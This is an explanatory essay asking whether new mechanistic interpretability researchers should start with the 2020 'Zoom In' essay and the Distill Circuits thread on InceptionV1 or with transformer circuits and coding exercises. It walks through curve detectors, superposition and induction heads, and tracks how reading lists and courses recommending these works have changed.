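# "Zoom In" and the Distill Circuits thread as a starting point for new interpretability researchers

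## What "Zoom In" and the Circuits thread say

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work by examining their internals. People who want to enter the field have often heard that they should start with *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues about a network that classifies images. Should a newcomer still read it first, now that so much of the field works on language models?

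"Zoom In" appeared on March 10, 2020 in Distill, a web journal whose articles were meant to combine explanation, code, data and interactive diagrams, an ideal Nielsen described in *Distill* (2017). Its six authors all worked at OpenAI. The essay opened the Circuits thread, a series of nine articles mostly about one image classifier, InceptionV1. Most interpretability research at the time tried to explain a whole network's behavior simply. Olah and colleagues wondered what would happen if people instead spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and the connections between them.

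### Neurons, weights and convolutions

A neural network is a long calculation that many small units, the neurons, carry out in stages. Each stage is a layer. A neuron takes the numbers that come out of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results together with a constant. If the sum is positive, the neuron passes it on. If it is negative, the neuron puts out zero, a rule that goes by the name ReLU. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation:

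$$\text{activation} = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b)$$

Researchers say that a neuron "fires" when this number is above zero. An earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive, and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them little by little over many example images until the network's answers are good. It doesn't produce any explanation of what each neuron is for.

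InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. Each neuron has one small grid of weights for each neuron it reads from, and the network applies that same grid at every position in the image, an operation called convolution. A neuron therefore has one activation per patch of the image, as Nanda notes in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. A person can look at the grid connecting two neurons in adjacent layers as a picture. According to Distill's index page for the thread, InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, which the team thought was few enough for a group of people to go through one by one.

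### Three claims

Olah and colleagues modeled their claims on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the other, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues mention this because they think a strong claim can be worth stating even if it later turns out false, and they call their own claims "deliberately speculative."

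"Zoom In" first claims that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. It corresponds to a direction, which is a linear combination of the neurons in a layer. Often the direction is just one neuron. In a layer of three neurons, "neuron 2" is a direction, and so is "half of neuron 1 plus half of neuron 3."

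This was contentious in 2020. Some researchers held that image networks respond mainly to texture, and that a neuron that seems to detect ears may really detect something that tends to occur alongside them. Olah and colleagues answer with examples, above all a family of curve detectors for which they give seven lines of evidence. They also draw on their long experience studying neurons, from which they had come to believe that the typical neuron (or in some cases another direction) is understandable. This is expert judgment, and the essay doesn't report what fraction of a random sample of neurons could be understood.

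"Zoom In" claims that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features, often fewer than a dozen, and the weights that connect them. A researcher who knows what two connected neurons respond to can interpret the weight between them.

Universality is the claim that similar features and circuits form in different models and tasks. "Zoom In" admits to having only anecdotal evidence for it. A couple of low-level features, including the curve detectors, had turned up in several other image networks (AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 among them) and in models trained on a different collection of photographs. Establishing the claim would require characterizing several features, showing that those same features recur in other models, rather than features that merely correlate with them, and then showing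 that the same weights connect them in each model. "Zoom In" does not do this work. According to the paper, circuits research could survive without universality, though it would be a different kind of research. If the strongest form of the claim is true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If the claim is mostly false, they would have to pick a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year."

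### Reading a curve detector from its weights

The essay's best argument for circuits is its worked example of curve detectors, neurons in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, count ten of them, each with its own preferred orientation. Their input comes mostly from line detectors and from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, mixed3a.

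The weights between an early detector and a later detector with the same orientation form a 5×5 grid. A band of strongly positive weights runs through the grid in the shape of the curve that the later neuron detects, and the weights around the band are small negative numbers or zeros.

Each cell of the grid stands for a position in the image patch. The network multiplies the early detector's activation at each position by the weight in that cell, then adds up all 25 products. The total is large only when the early detector fires at many cells along the band, and it fires where there is a piece of curve at its preferred angle. So the later neuron responds to smaller curves that lie tangent to an arc at many points along it.

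For example, suppose five cells in the band have weight 2, the others have weight 0, and the early detector's activation is 10 wherever it meets a piece of curve. A complete arc then contributes 5 × 2 × 10 = 100, and a stray fragment in just one of the five cells contributes 20. If the constant *b* is −60, the arc produces an activation of 40 and the fragment produces none. The real neurons are similarly selective. For one of the ten, Cammarata and colleagues found that the sum before the ReLU averages about −200 over the dataset, and that the neuron fires in only 11% of cases.

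If the early detector has the opposite orientation, the band is still there but its weights are negative, so a curve that bends the wrong way lowers the total at every point. When the two orientations are close but not identical, the weights are positive and often stronger on the side of the arc where the detectors align better. When the later detector's orientation turns by 90 degrees, the matching grid of weights turns by 90 degrees too. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) repeats the example with four detectors at right angles to one another and calls this kind of symmetry equivariance.

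The picture is somewhat neater than the network. The authors say they picked those four detectors because their weights are clean. In InceptionV1, the connection passes through a narrow intermediate layer, so the authors reconstruct the 5×5 grid by multiplying two sets of weights together, ignoring a ReLU in between. They also do not understand the role of a long tail of smaller weights.

A second circuit, for dog heads, spans four layers. ImageNet, the photograph collection that InceptionV1 learned from, includes about a hundred kinds of dog, and the network has many dog neurons. Over three layers, one pathway handles heads that face left and a mirror-image pathway handles heads that face right, and each inhibits the other. Later neurons then respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases." They were surprised that training could find it,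 because the network could have used the cruder method of responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The final dog-head neurons also receive input through more direct routes, so the two pathways are only a partial explanation. Olah and colleagues planned a fuller study in which they would edit the weights to test their account, but no later article in the thread is mainly about this circuit.

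### Neurons with several meanings

Other neurons respond to several unrelated things, and "Zoom In" calls these polysemantic. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these have something subtle in common, Olah and colleagues used feature visualization, a method described in an earlier Distill article, *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017). It starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to make a chosen neuron activate more strongly, so whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the activation. The images for this neuron show whiskers and cat eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no shared shape.

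These neurons are a serious problem for reading circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, there are 25 possible connections between meanings. The network has only one set of weights for all 25, so a researcher cannot study each connection separately, which is possible with the curve detectors.

"Zoom In" traces one case of how neurons come to mix unrelated features. A neuron in a middle layer, mixed4c, detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its image patch and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car feature spreads over a number of neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, rather than passing to another dedicated car neuron. Because the network already had a clean car neuron before the mixing occurred, the mixing doesn't seem to come from difficulty in telling cars and dogs apart.

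"Zoom In" calls this superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. It suggests that this saves neurons for more important tasks. A photograph seldom contains a car and a dog in the same place, so a later layer can usually recover the right feature from the combination of neurons that fires. Superposition is geometrically possible because a space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. In 2020, "Zoom In" expressed the hope that someone would find a way to "unfold" a network into pure features, or to train networks that have no polysemantic neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a much later paper in the same line of research, still describes reading a network like a computer program as an "ambitious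 hope" and superposition as an obstacle to it.

### Interpretability as a natural science

Part of "Zoom In" discusses method, drawing on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn distinguished normal science, in which a research community shares a paradigm, from periods in which it has none and researchers struggle to be productive. Olah and colleagues thought interpretability was in such a period in 2020. People disagreed about what to study, how to study it and what counted as a good result. Some wanted benchmarks, as in the rest of machine learning, while others, with a background in human-computer interaction, wanted to test whether explanations helped users.

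"Zoom In" proposes studying a neural network the way a biologist studies an organism, and making falsifiable claims about it. Claims about a whole network are hard to make precise and harder to get right. Small circuits are more manageable, because anyone who understands one should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited, but each claim then covers very little of the network. The authors expect that, with enough effort, statements about a model's behavior could be broken down into statements about circuits, but they present this as a hope and have no example of it for a whole model.

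"Zoom In" ends with the microscope, which by its account languished as a scientific tool for around fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. Hooke's discovery was qualitative but still changed biology, so interpretability researchers need not be embarrassed that much of their evidence consists of pictures. This is a fair plea for patience, but it gives no independent reason to think that networks contain anything like cells. Readers have to look for that in the paper's earlier examples of curves, dogs and cars.

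### The rest of the thread

Eight more articles followed over the next thirteen months:

- An overview of InceptionV1's first five layers sorts their 1,056 neurons into families, many of which the authors regard as categories of convenience.
- *Curve Detectors* is a long test of whether the ten curve neurons really detect curves. For one experiment Cammarata labeled more than 800 images by hand.
- The equivariance article collects neurons that are rotated, flipped, resized or recolored copies of one another.
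- Fifteen neurons that the team had not expected to find are the subject of *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021). They respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, which helps to locate the edge of an object against a blurred background.
- Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, work out the curve algorithm from the weights and rebuild it by hand.
- Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare weights to the machine code of a compiled program and explain how to display them so that a person can read them.
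- InceptionV1 splits most of its layers into parallel branches, and related neurons gather in the same one. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found all 30 curve-related features of mixed3b in a branch that holds 96 of the layer's 480 neurons.
- Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Banding*, examine horizontal stripes in the last convolutional layer's weights. When they trained networks on images turned by 90 degrees, the stripes turned as well.

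The last two look at structures much larger than a circuit, and Petrov and colleagues say that small scale had been one of the approach's major limitations. The thread also published less than it planned, since Distill's index announces three articles on curve detectors but lists only two.

On July 2, 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus that might become indefinite. They were volunteers, several had burned out, and they had often spent 50 hours or more editing an early article. They also no longer believed that a journal was the best way to support this kind of work, and they encouraged authors to publish on their own websites. Existing threads could still add articles, but the Circuits thread added none, though its index still includes a statement that more will follow. The last issue listed in Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* is from September 2021, and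 Distill's home page now describes the hiatus as indefinite. The articles remain free to read online, with a copy at the Internet Archive.

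## The case for reading "Zoom In" first

The most detailed recommendation of "Zoom In" comes from Nanda's *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers* (October 2022), which sorts the field's literature into four groups by priority and puts "Zoom In" in the top group. Nanda, who has written several guides for newcomers, meant the list for people trying to enter the field, especially those interested in language models. He names parts to skim or skip in many of the papers, but recommends engaging deeply with all of "Zoom In".

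The top group also includes two later papers, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and *Toy Models of Superposition*. Nanda lists "Zoom In" before them but notes that the order within each group is arbitrary, so he recommended it as one of three things to read early. *Curve Detectors* and *Curve Circuits* are in the second group. The rest of the thread is in the third, which Nanda suggests skimming, then reading more closely whatever interests the reader.

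Nanda has since marked the list as old and pointed readers to a 2024 version. He also gave "Zoom In" to participants in a weekend hackathon as their introduction to the field, though most of his other advice was about transformers, coding tools and choosing a problem.

Several courses have used the essay too. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, made "Zoom In" the first core reading on interpretability in *Unit 6* of its 2023 alignment course and left the rest of the thread optional. BlueDot describes the essay as a cornerstone of the field, and suggests that less technical readers start with the older article on feature visualization. Another version of the course must be more recent, because its optional readings include an Anthropic paper from 2024. Its *Unit 6* lists "Zoom In" second, after a general introduction to mechanistic interpretability. The essay is also the last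 of four core readings in *Unit 4* of a shorter, fast-track BlueDot course.

BlueDot's reading lists are still online, but nothing in them indicates that the courses still run, so they show only that BlueDot once recommended the essay.

The most recent recommendation with a firm date comes from the University of California, Berkeley. In *AI Interpretability*, Fithian (2026) tentatively scheduled "Zoom In" as the only February 6 reading for a spring 2026 graduate reading group, calling it the "canonical introduction" to mechanistic interpretability. However, the schedule starts with a 2024 review of the field, and the second week is about neuroscience. The week after "Zoom In" covers two 2025 essays in which Nanda questions the field's most ambitious goals.

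Princeton's course NEU-PSY-502 has a copy of "Zoom In" among the files for its eleventh class. This is weaker evidence, since the file has no course year on it and a posted file isn't necessarily required reading.

### Why people who study language models read about dogs and curves

Nanda recommends "Zoom In" because it is fairly short, conceptual rather than technical, and very important. He wants readers to take away its perspective on features and circuits, which he regards as a way of thinking about networks in general, with the image circuits as examples that ground it. The examples still matter to him. His second group includes a later conceptual essay in a similar spirit, which he warns may suit some readers less well because it has fewer concrete examples.

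The essay also requires little background. A reader has to know what neurons, weights and convolutions are, but nothing about transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Olah made a similar choice when introducing the field to an audience in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). He began with convolutional networks and covered transformers only briefly, near the end, because they quickly become messy and need detailed mathematics. A transformer has a residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, so any layer can directly affect any later one. It also has attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. In an image network, by contrast, a newcomer can look at the weights from a dog-head neuron to a neuron for a dog's head and neck, and see that they are positive on the side where the head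 should be.

In his talk, Olah explains the aim of this work by extending the thread's comparison between weights and compiled code. A compiler turns source code into a binary that a machine can run but people can hardly read. Training produces something like the binary directly, without any source code, and mechanistic interpretability tries to reconstruct what the source code might have been. Features are like the program's variables. Feature visualizations are like variable names, which suggest what each neuron is for but don't settle it.

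The order of work follows from the analogy. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of conference slides, describes two steps, first correctly understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them. By Olah's count, the team then understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, covering about 80% of the early layers. If the team had misread those neurons, its reading of the weights would be wrong too.

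Nanda says the goal of reading "Zoom In" is to understand the worldview it defends, and that its claims are "definitely not obviously true." Distill likewise described the thread as early-stage exploratory research. Nanda suggests that readers consider what the world would look like if the claims were true or false, and what evidence could persuade them either way. This is hard for most of the essay's claims but much easier for those about curve detectors, because the thread includes two long articles of evidence about them.

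### Do curve detectors detect curves?

In the 2023 talk, Olah recalled a longtime colleague saying matter-of-factly that all interpretability research was obviously bullshit. The curve articles are the thread's most thorough response to such doubt. The team chose curves partly because they fall between features that nearly everyone accepted, such as edges, and features that many researchers doubted, such as ears and faces. Curves are also easy to draw, which makes controlled experiments possible.

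*Curve Detectors* separates four things that "these neurons detect curves" can mean: the neurons respond to curves themselves, rather than to something that tends to occur alongside curves; they respond to curves of many sizes, colors and textures; they have no other meaningful function; and as a family they cover every orientation. Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments, four about what makes the neurons fire and three about the weights.

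"Zoom In" uses feature visualization as one argument that curve neurons detect curves. Images optimized to make one of these neurons fire as strongly as possible always show a curve, even when the optimization explicitly rewards variety among the images. This is causal evidence, but only about what makes the neuron fire most strongly. The neuron could still respond weakly to something quite different.

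The researchers therefore also look at ordinary photographs. Those that activate a curve neuron most strongly contain curves at the right orientation, while those that activate it more weakly contain curves that are too flat or slightly turned. Many of the top photographs for one neuron, 3b:379, show clocks. To find out whether the neuron is responding to the clocks or just to their curves, the researchers go back to the sum inside the neuron, where each term $w_ix_i$ is one earlier neuron's contribution. They turn these contributions into a picture, which shows the curves.

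In the hand-labeling experiment, Cammarata sorted images into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves turned more than 45 degrees away, without seeing how strongly 3b:379 had responded to each. The labels separated cleanly by activation, but Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of the images that made the neuron fire. Afterimages from staring at so many curves may have contributed to this. The contribution pictures revealed subtle curves in many of these images, and *Curve Detectors* describes the neuron's performance on them as superhuman. This evidence is slightly circular, since the pictures come from the network's own line and curve neurons.

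There is also a problem with counting. Clear curves are rare in photographs, and the neuron usually doesn't fire or fires weakly. Most of the images that count as curves therefore fall among the weak or silent cases, perhaps partly through labeling errors. The researchers decided to weight each activation by its size as well as its frequency:

$$\text{contribution of activation level } a = a \times p(a)$$

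Here $p(a)$ is the probability of that level. For example, a level of 500 that occurs once in 1,000 images contributes 0.5 to the neuron's average output, the same as a level of 5 that occurs once in 10. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379, which would not persuade many skeptics on its own. The researchers call the measure conservative and attribute the other 45% to labeling errors and noisy images that make the neuron misfire.

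Synthetic images are more convincing because the researchers control what is in them. Simple drawings of curves can raise a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average, and color and brightness make little difference. The neurons respond partially to straight edges at the right angle, and to a sharp corner when one side lines up with the curve they prefer. The response grows as the researchers round the corner into an arc, as one would expect from a circuit that adds up short pieces of line and curve along an arc. But the drawings also showed that barely visible changes in a curve can move the activation by several standard deviations, and the researchers call the detectors fragile.

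Rotating an image tests whether the ten neurons are a family. If you gradually rotate a photograph that activates one neuron, that neuron stops firing and the next one starts. Together they cover the full circle, although *Curve Detectors* notes two large gaps between neighboring orientations. Neurons that respond to two kinds of curve help fill these gaps.

The other three arguments concern the circuit. A researcher can work out from the incoming weights how the neurons detect curves. The outgoing weights connect the curve detectors to neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, which use them as one would expect. Setting the weights by hand to follow the same method produces neurons that behave similarly.

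Olah and colleagues accept that these arguments don't rule out a rare second stimulus, but they think the evidence meets the standards of neuroscience, where several of the methods come from. Someone who doubts the conclusion can now say which of the four meanings they dispute and which experiment is inadequate. Learning to make objections this specific is probably the most useful thing a newcomer can get from the curve articles.

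The approach also works for less clear-cut neurons. Olah asks whether a supposed dog-head neuron might instead detect snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. Feature visualization produces a snout, eyes and fur arranged like a head, which counts against both alternatives. In another test, the team removed a neuron for right-facing heads and necks, and the network began to misclassify animals facing right.

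### Building the circuit by hand

The handmade version, the most demanding of the seven tests, is the subject of *Curve Circuits*. Olah built the first one, and Cammarata expanded it for the article. It is a "clean room" reimplementation, which means its maker chose the weights by understanding the method, not by copying them from InceptionV1.

The method runs over five layers. The earliest neurons are Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a particular angle. Later layers combine these into detectors for rough lines, then for cleaner lines and small curves, and finally for full curves. Bands of positive weights appear at every step.

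The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, far too many to choose one at a time. But its neurons come largely in rotated copies, and anyone who understands one copy can work out the others, which reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50. Olah could therefore write a small Python program to fill in the weights for hundreds of neurons.

The handmade neurons respond to synthetic curves much like the natural ones do, across a range of radii and orientations. They handle variation in color and texture worse than the natural neurons, which are largely unaffected by it. So the researchers understood how the circuit handles shape well enough to rebuild it, but their version left out some of what makes the original work on real photographs. Some of the small weights they could not explain may account for the difference.

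Many different sets of weights could detect curves, so a match in behavior would not prove much by itself. But the researchers first read the method off the network's own weights, then showed that it is enough to produce similar behavior. They could easily have given a plausible explanation of the weights that failed when someone tried to implement it.

Nanda calls the two curve articles a gold standard of what good interpretability can look like, and asks readers to think about why their evidence is so strong. The team expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months gathering that evidence. *Curve Detectors* defends the wider project by arguing that researchers can usually understand the basics of a neuron family quickly by looking at feature visualizations and the photographs that activate it most.

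Quick checks of what a neuron responds to are less reliable in language models. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a paper on Nanda's list about an early language model, found a consistent pattern in the texts that most activated a neuron, but a very different pattern when the texts came from another collection. Nanda says that feature visualization, the thread's other quick check, doesn't really transfer to language models. He also warns that a number of the techniques in the curve articles won't generalize, and tells readers to work out which ones will.

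## The case for starting with transformers or with code

Readers who go from "Zoom In" to a language model soon meet parts that InceptionV1 doesn't have. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) wrote *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* to explain some of them. They worked at the AI company Anthropic, where Olah led the project, and wanted to do for language models what the Circuits thread had done for an image model.

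"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" studies transformers with at most two layers, because full-sized models were too complicated to start with (GPT-3 has 96 layers). It also leaves out the MLP layers, the blocks of ordinary neurons that normally alternate with the attention layers.

### Where to look and what to copy

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It first turns each token of the text into a vector, using an embedding matrix $W_E$. Each layer then reads these vectors and adds its own output to them. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector at each position into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The residual stream is the running vector at each position:

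$$x_{\text{after layer } n} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \text{output}_1 + \text{output}_2 + \dots + \text{output}_n$$

Because the residual stream is a plain sum, whatever one layer adds remains available to every later layer unless a layer in between cancels it. To see how much layer 40 picks up from layer 2, a researcher can multiply the output weights of layer 2 by the input weights of layer 40. Elhage and colleagues call the product "virtual weights".

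The residual stream is also harder to study in the way that "Zoom In" studies neurons. A neuron in InceptionV1 applies ReLU to its own weighted sum of inputs, which is some reason to expect training to make that neuron represent something by itself. The residual stream has no such function acting on each entry. You could rotate the whole vector, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior, so there is little reason to expect any single entry to mean anything. Many neurons also share the stream. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

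The standard description of an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, involves queries, keys and values. Elhage and colleagues rearrange the same mathematics into two parts that a researcher can study separately. The QK part sets where the head looks. For a head working at position *i*, the attention it pays to position *j*, at or before *i*, is

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(x_i^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, x_j\right)$$

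The expression in brackets is a score for how well the two positions match. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The OV part sets what the head copies from the positions it attends to:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The head adds this output to the residual stream at position *i*. The four matrices affect the output only through the two products $W_Q^T W_K$ and $W_O W_V$. Running a model with these products would be very inefficient, but a person studying it has only two matrices to understand for each head.

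In a one-layer model, both parts of an attention head can be written out as tables of tokens. $W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E$ shows how strongly each token attends to every other token, and $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ shows how much each attended token raises the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" mostly looks for the largest ones.

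Some of the findings in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" would be hard to guess without looking inside the model. For example, a head might help to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK part makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep". The OV part then depends only on "keep", so it raises the probability of "mind" and "bay" in both cases. This also makes the model more likely to write "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The paper reports that such bugs are common, and they occur because a head determines where it attends separately from what it copies.

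### How an induction head works

Most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying. They attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and make those tokens more likely. Two-layer models develop induction heads, a better mechanism that continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text.

Take a text of four tokens, "lamp river seven lamp". If the sequence is repeating, the next token should be "river".

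1. In the first layer, a head that attends to the previous token copies information forward by one position. The residual stream at position 2 now contains "river" and also, separately, the information that the token before it was "lamp".
2. In the second layer, the induction head works at position 4, where the current token is "lamp". Its QK part gives a high score to any position whose previous token was "lamp", and only position 2 fits.
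3. Suppose that position 2 scores 5 and the other three positions score 0. After softmax, position 2 gets a weight of $e^5/(e^5+3)$, or about 0.98.
4. The OV part copies "river" from position 2 and raises its logit, so the model predicts "river".

This needs two layers because heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't use one another's output. In a one-layer model, the vector for "river" at position 2 contains no information about the token before it. A head at position 4 could match "lamp" with the earlier "lamp" at position 1, but the vector at position 1 contains no information about the token that came next. Elhage and colleagues call the two-layer arrangement K-composition because the earlier head's output goes into the keys of the later one (the $W_K x_j$ in the formula).

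One-layer models can do something similar in a special case. The name "Ralph" is often one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. A single head at "R" can attend back to an earlier one-token "Ralph" and predict "alph", because that token contains both pieces.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* tests its account of induction heads by giving the two-layer model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help here, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. As with the drawings in *Curve Detectors*, the input looks nothing like the training data.

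The four steps are the simplest version of the mechanism. The authors later found a bug in their code that had hidden some connections between heads. In the corrected results, two induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, but the previous-token head is as important as before.

Induction heads appear in large language models as well as toy ones. Elhage and colleagues report that large models form many of them, also through K-composition with a previous-token head. They think these heads are a central reason why language models can pick up patterns from their input without further training.

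### Comparing the two starting points

| | "Zoom In" | Elhage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | InceptionV1, an image classifier | Language models with at most two layers and no MLPs |
| Unit of analysis | Neurons and the weights between them | Attention heads and paths through the residual stream |
| Prerequisites | Neurons, weights and convolutions | Linear algebra and a detailed grasp of transformers |
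| Difficulty | Fairly short and mostly conceptual | Long, dense and mathematical |
| Transfer to current work | Ideas about features and circuits | Concepts for analyzing transformers, but little about MLP layers |

The difference in difficulty is large. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Nanda calls the paper the coolest he has worked on, but also "very long and dense and at times confusing". He recorded a three-hour read-through of it with commentary.

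In his 2024 reading list, Nanda recommends being able to code a basic transformer from scratch, such as GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model, before reading the paper. He also tells readers to skim or skip the parts on eigenvalues and tensor products, which he thinks take the most effort for the least insight. Even without those parts, the paper requires much more preparation than "Zoom In", which a beginner could read in an afternoon.

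Nanda adds that the paper somewhat overstates how fully people can understand tiny attention-only transformers mathematically. The paper does hedge this claim by comparing understanding a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, where the method is no mystery but there is far too much detail for anyone to keep in mind. Newcomers should probably treat the induction head as the paper's best-explained mechanism, and not assume that everything else in the model is equally clear.

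The missing MLP layers are a more serious gap, since they hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues call their absence a major weakness. Multiplying matrices together doesn't work through an MLP layer, because its neurons apply a nonlinear function. For these layers, they expect researchers to need the Circuits thread's approach, which means working out what the neurons represent, how the network computes them and what they affect. In 2021 they had little success finding language-model neurons they could interpret.

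So the paper doesn't make the ideas in "Zoom In" obsolete, and it even draws on convolutions. A convolution has separate weights for each relative position, and an attention head that always looks one token back acts like the weights for one of those positions. Other heads attend to positions that depend on the content of the text. Someone who has seen how a 5×5 grid of weights detects a curve may find attention easier to understand as a more flexible version of the same operation.

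### How Nanda's advice changed

Nanda's 2022 list put "Zoom In" in its top group. In another early guide, on getting started with transformers, he suggests the essay only to readers who have no idea what mechanistic interpretability is. The steps that follow are mostly about code, and he says learners should spend at least a third of their time writing it.

Nanda's mid-2024 list opens with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, the only entry under foundational work. The list omits "Zoom In" and the two curve articles he had called a gold standard. Nanda describes the new list as massively biased toward recent work more relevant to the cutting edge, but he hasn't said why he dropped the essay. He co-authored the paper he now puts first and admits to recommending a lot of his own work, so the ranking is not an independent judgment.

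In the 2024 list, Nanda also recommends starting with code rather than papers for two important techniques, activation patching and sparse autoencoders. He points readers to the tutorials from ARENA, a set of coding exercises in which learners build and examine models themselves.

He went further in a guide for aspiring researchers that he published in September 2025. Its first stage lasts at most a month of full-time work, or about 200 hours. Learners code a simple transformer from scratch, then do selected ARENA exercises and learn to use a software library for examining models. Nanda considers four techniques essential, and he wants learners to be able to code each of them on a small model:

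- **Activation patching.** The researcher runs a model on two similar prompts, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. For example, the prompts might ask which sport Michael Jordan plays and which sport Babe Ruth plays.
- **Linear probes.** These are simple classifiers, trained on a model's activations to test whether they contain some piece of information.
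- **Sparse autoencoders.** These are small networks that rewrite activations as a sparse sum of feature directions. Learners only have to use one, not train it.
- **Maximally activating examples.** The researcher looks for the inputs that make part of a model respond most strongly, as the Circuits thread did with photographs.

The guide doesn't assign "Zoom In" at this stage or mention it later. The transformer paper also has a smaller role than it did in the 2024 list. Nanda highly recommends giving it to a chatbot and asking for exercises that test the learner's intuitions about transformers. He still wants learners to read at least one paper of their choice carefully and in full, and tells them to skim most of the others. After the first month, learners spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each.

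Nanda puts code first because mechanistic interpretability is an empirical science. A simple experiment on a small model can take minutes, so learners find out quickly when they have misunderstood something. He says that people from academic backgrounds often make the mistake of reading for months before they write any code.

This is a good argument for someone who has already decided to do research, because reading about patching gives little sense of how often an attractive explanation fails when you test it. Nanda also favors trying research before reading a lot for people who are still deciding. When a reader asked how long to spend choosing a research area, he replied that a weekend project would probably tell people more about whether the field suits them than a lot of reading, though he thinks trying things out is less helpful for people who mainly want to think about how the research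 could make AI safer.

Parts of the transformer-first approach are also dated. In the 2025 guide, Nanda advises against new projects that only identify which attention heads and layers a model uses for some task. Such components often have no single clear meaning, so finding circuits made of them tended not to lead to deeper insight. He still thinks the older circuit work is worth learning about. But a newcomer who masters attention heads, like a reader of "Zoom In", has learned background for current research.

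About a year and a half after the 2024 version of his reading list, Nanda wrote that it "direly needs an update" because the field had progressed and his own views had changed. He doesn't seem to have published a newer version.

### What courses assign in 2026

Fithian's reading group at Berkeley assigned "Zoom In" in spring 2026, but two other recent programs manage without it.

The readings for Neural Mechanics, a spring course from David Bau's interpretability lab, include neither "Zoom In" nor the paper by Elhage and colleagues (Northeastern University, 2026). Students must already know linear algebra, probability, deep learning and some programming. They work in teams that include a doctoral student from outside computer science, and each team tries to produce a publishable paper on how language models represent a concept from that student's field.

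The first week on methods covers the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through a model to see what the model would predict at that point. Students therefore meet the residual stream almost immediately, through a tool they can use. They have to pitch a project by the end of that week and present their first plots the week after. Circuits don't come up until week 8, when all three readings are about language models.

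The course does use one example from images, though. Bau Lab's *Week 0* opens with the question of whether the concepts inside language models differ from words. It then uses a network that generates images of bedrooms to explain its first research method, which is removing parts of a network to see what they do. Researchers marked the pixels lit by a lamp in one image, then removed each of the network's 9,000 style neurons in turn to see which most affected those pixels. One neuron switched lamps on and off across many bedrooms. The lesson then presents several studies of language models as extensions of the same approach. So the lab seems to agree with Olah that images are a good way to explain this research, although it uses a different example and covers it in part of one class.

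An earlier class from the same lab taught the theory of transformers after some methods. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, describe an October 2024 session that paused new methods to study the overall structure of the transformer. They hoped a common notation would give students a "unified mental map" for reading other papers. The paper by Elhage and colleagues has much the same purpose, and this class suggests that students can also learn such a map after some experience with methods.

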